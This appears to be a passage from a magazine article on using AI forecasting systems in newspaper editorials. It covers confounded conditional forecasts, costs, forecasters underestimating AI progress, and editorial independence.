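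Accurate conditional forecasts can mislead. Suppose that tension in the Gulf is equally likely to be high or low. When it is high, there is an 80% chance of a deal and a 15% chance of a Saudi bomb. When it is low, the chances are 20% and 3%. Suppose also that a deal has no effect on the chance of a bomb. The correct forecast for a bomb is still 12.6% if there is a deal and 5.4% if there isn't, because deals mostly happen when tension is high. A leader writer who saw these forecasts might wrongly conclude that a deal more than doubles the chance of a bomb.

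The remedy is to make separate forecasts for high and low tension, then compare the forecasts with and without the deal at the same level of tension. Ten such factors with two possible values each make 1,024 combinations. As Alexander notes, it would be crazy to ask people for so many forecasts, but an AI can produce them for a little more money. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. Nobody can see what would have happened without the deal, so the institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game that they can replay from the same point with one decision changed. That should give a first idea of whether AI can tell a cause from a coincidence, though the game is much simpler than the Middle East.

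Superforecasters and AI systems are also weak at predicting long-term and very unusual events, or at least there is too little evidence that they can do it well. They have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it solved one. Forecasters who lean towards the status quo will usually be right, but they will do worst when the world is changing fast, which is when readers most want guidance.

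For a newspaper, the best immediate use of an AI forecaster is probably as a benchmark for its own forecasts. Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes. At that price, one forecast for each of five leaders a week would cost about $2,000 a year. If the editors recorded the AI's probability on the day of publication, a later auditor could tell how bold each leader's forecast was without reconstructing the consensus, and hindsight couldn't have affected the number. It wouldn't matter much for this purpose if the AI had copied a market price, since market prices are a good record of the consensus.

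Replacing the writers' own forecasts with the AI's would be a worse idea. Harford compares it to having a language model write an essay. The essay may be excellent, but the person who asked for it misses the thinking that goes into drafting. He is also uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control these systems. That is a practical problem for The Economist, which writes leaders about those companies. One of the July 25th headlines was "Should you be afraid of Elon Musk", and Musk's company xAI makes one of the best forecasters.

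Leader writers may also find it hard to accept the answers AI forecasters give. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely America and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. People in his movement have put a great deal of money and effort into getting such a treaty. He decided that AI forecasters were probably not good at this kind of question, but admitted that he had rejected them the first time they really challenged his views. He could have accepted the estimates and still supported the treaty, because even a 1% chance may be worth campaigning for if the treaty would do enough good. Leader writers could make the same argument, as long as they also told readers how unlikely the treaty was.
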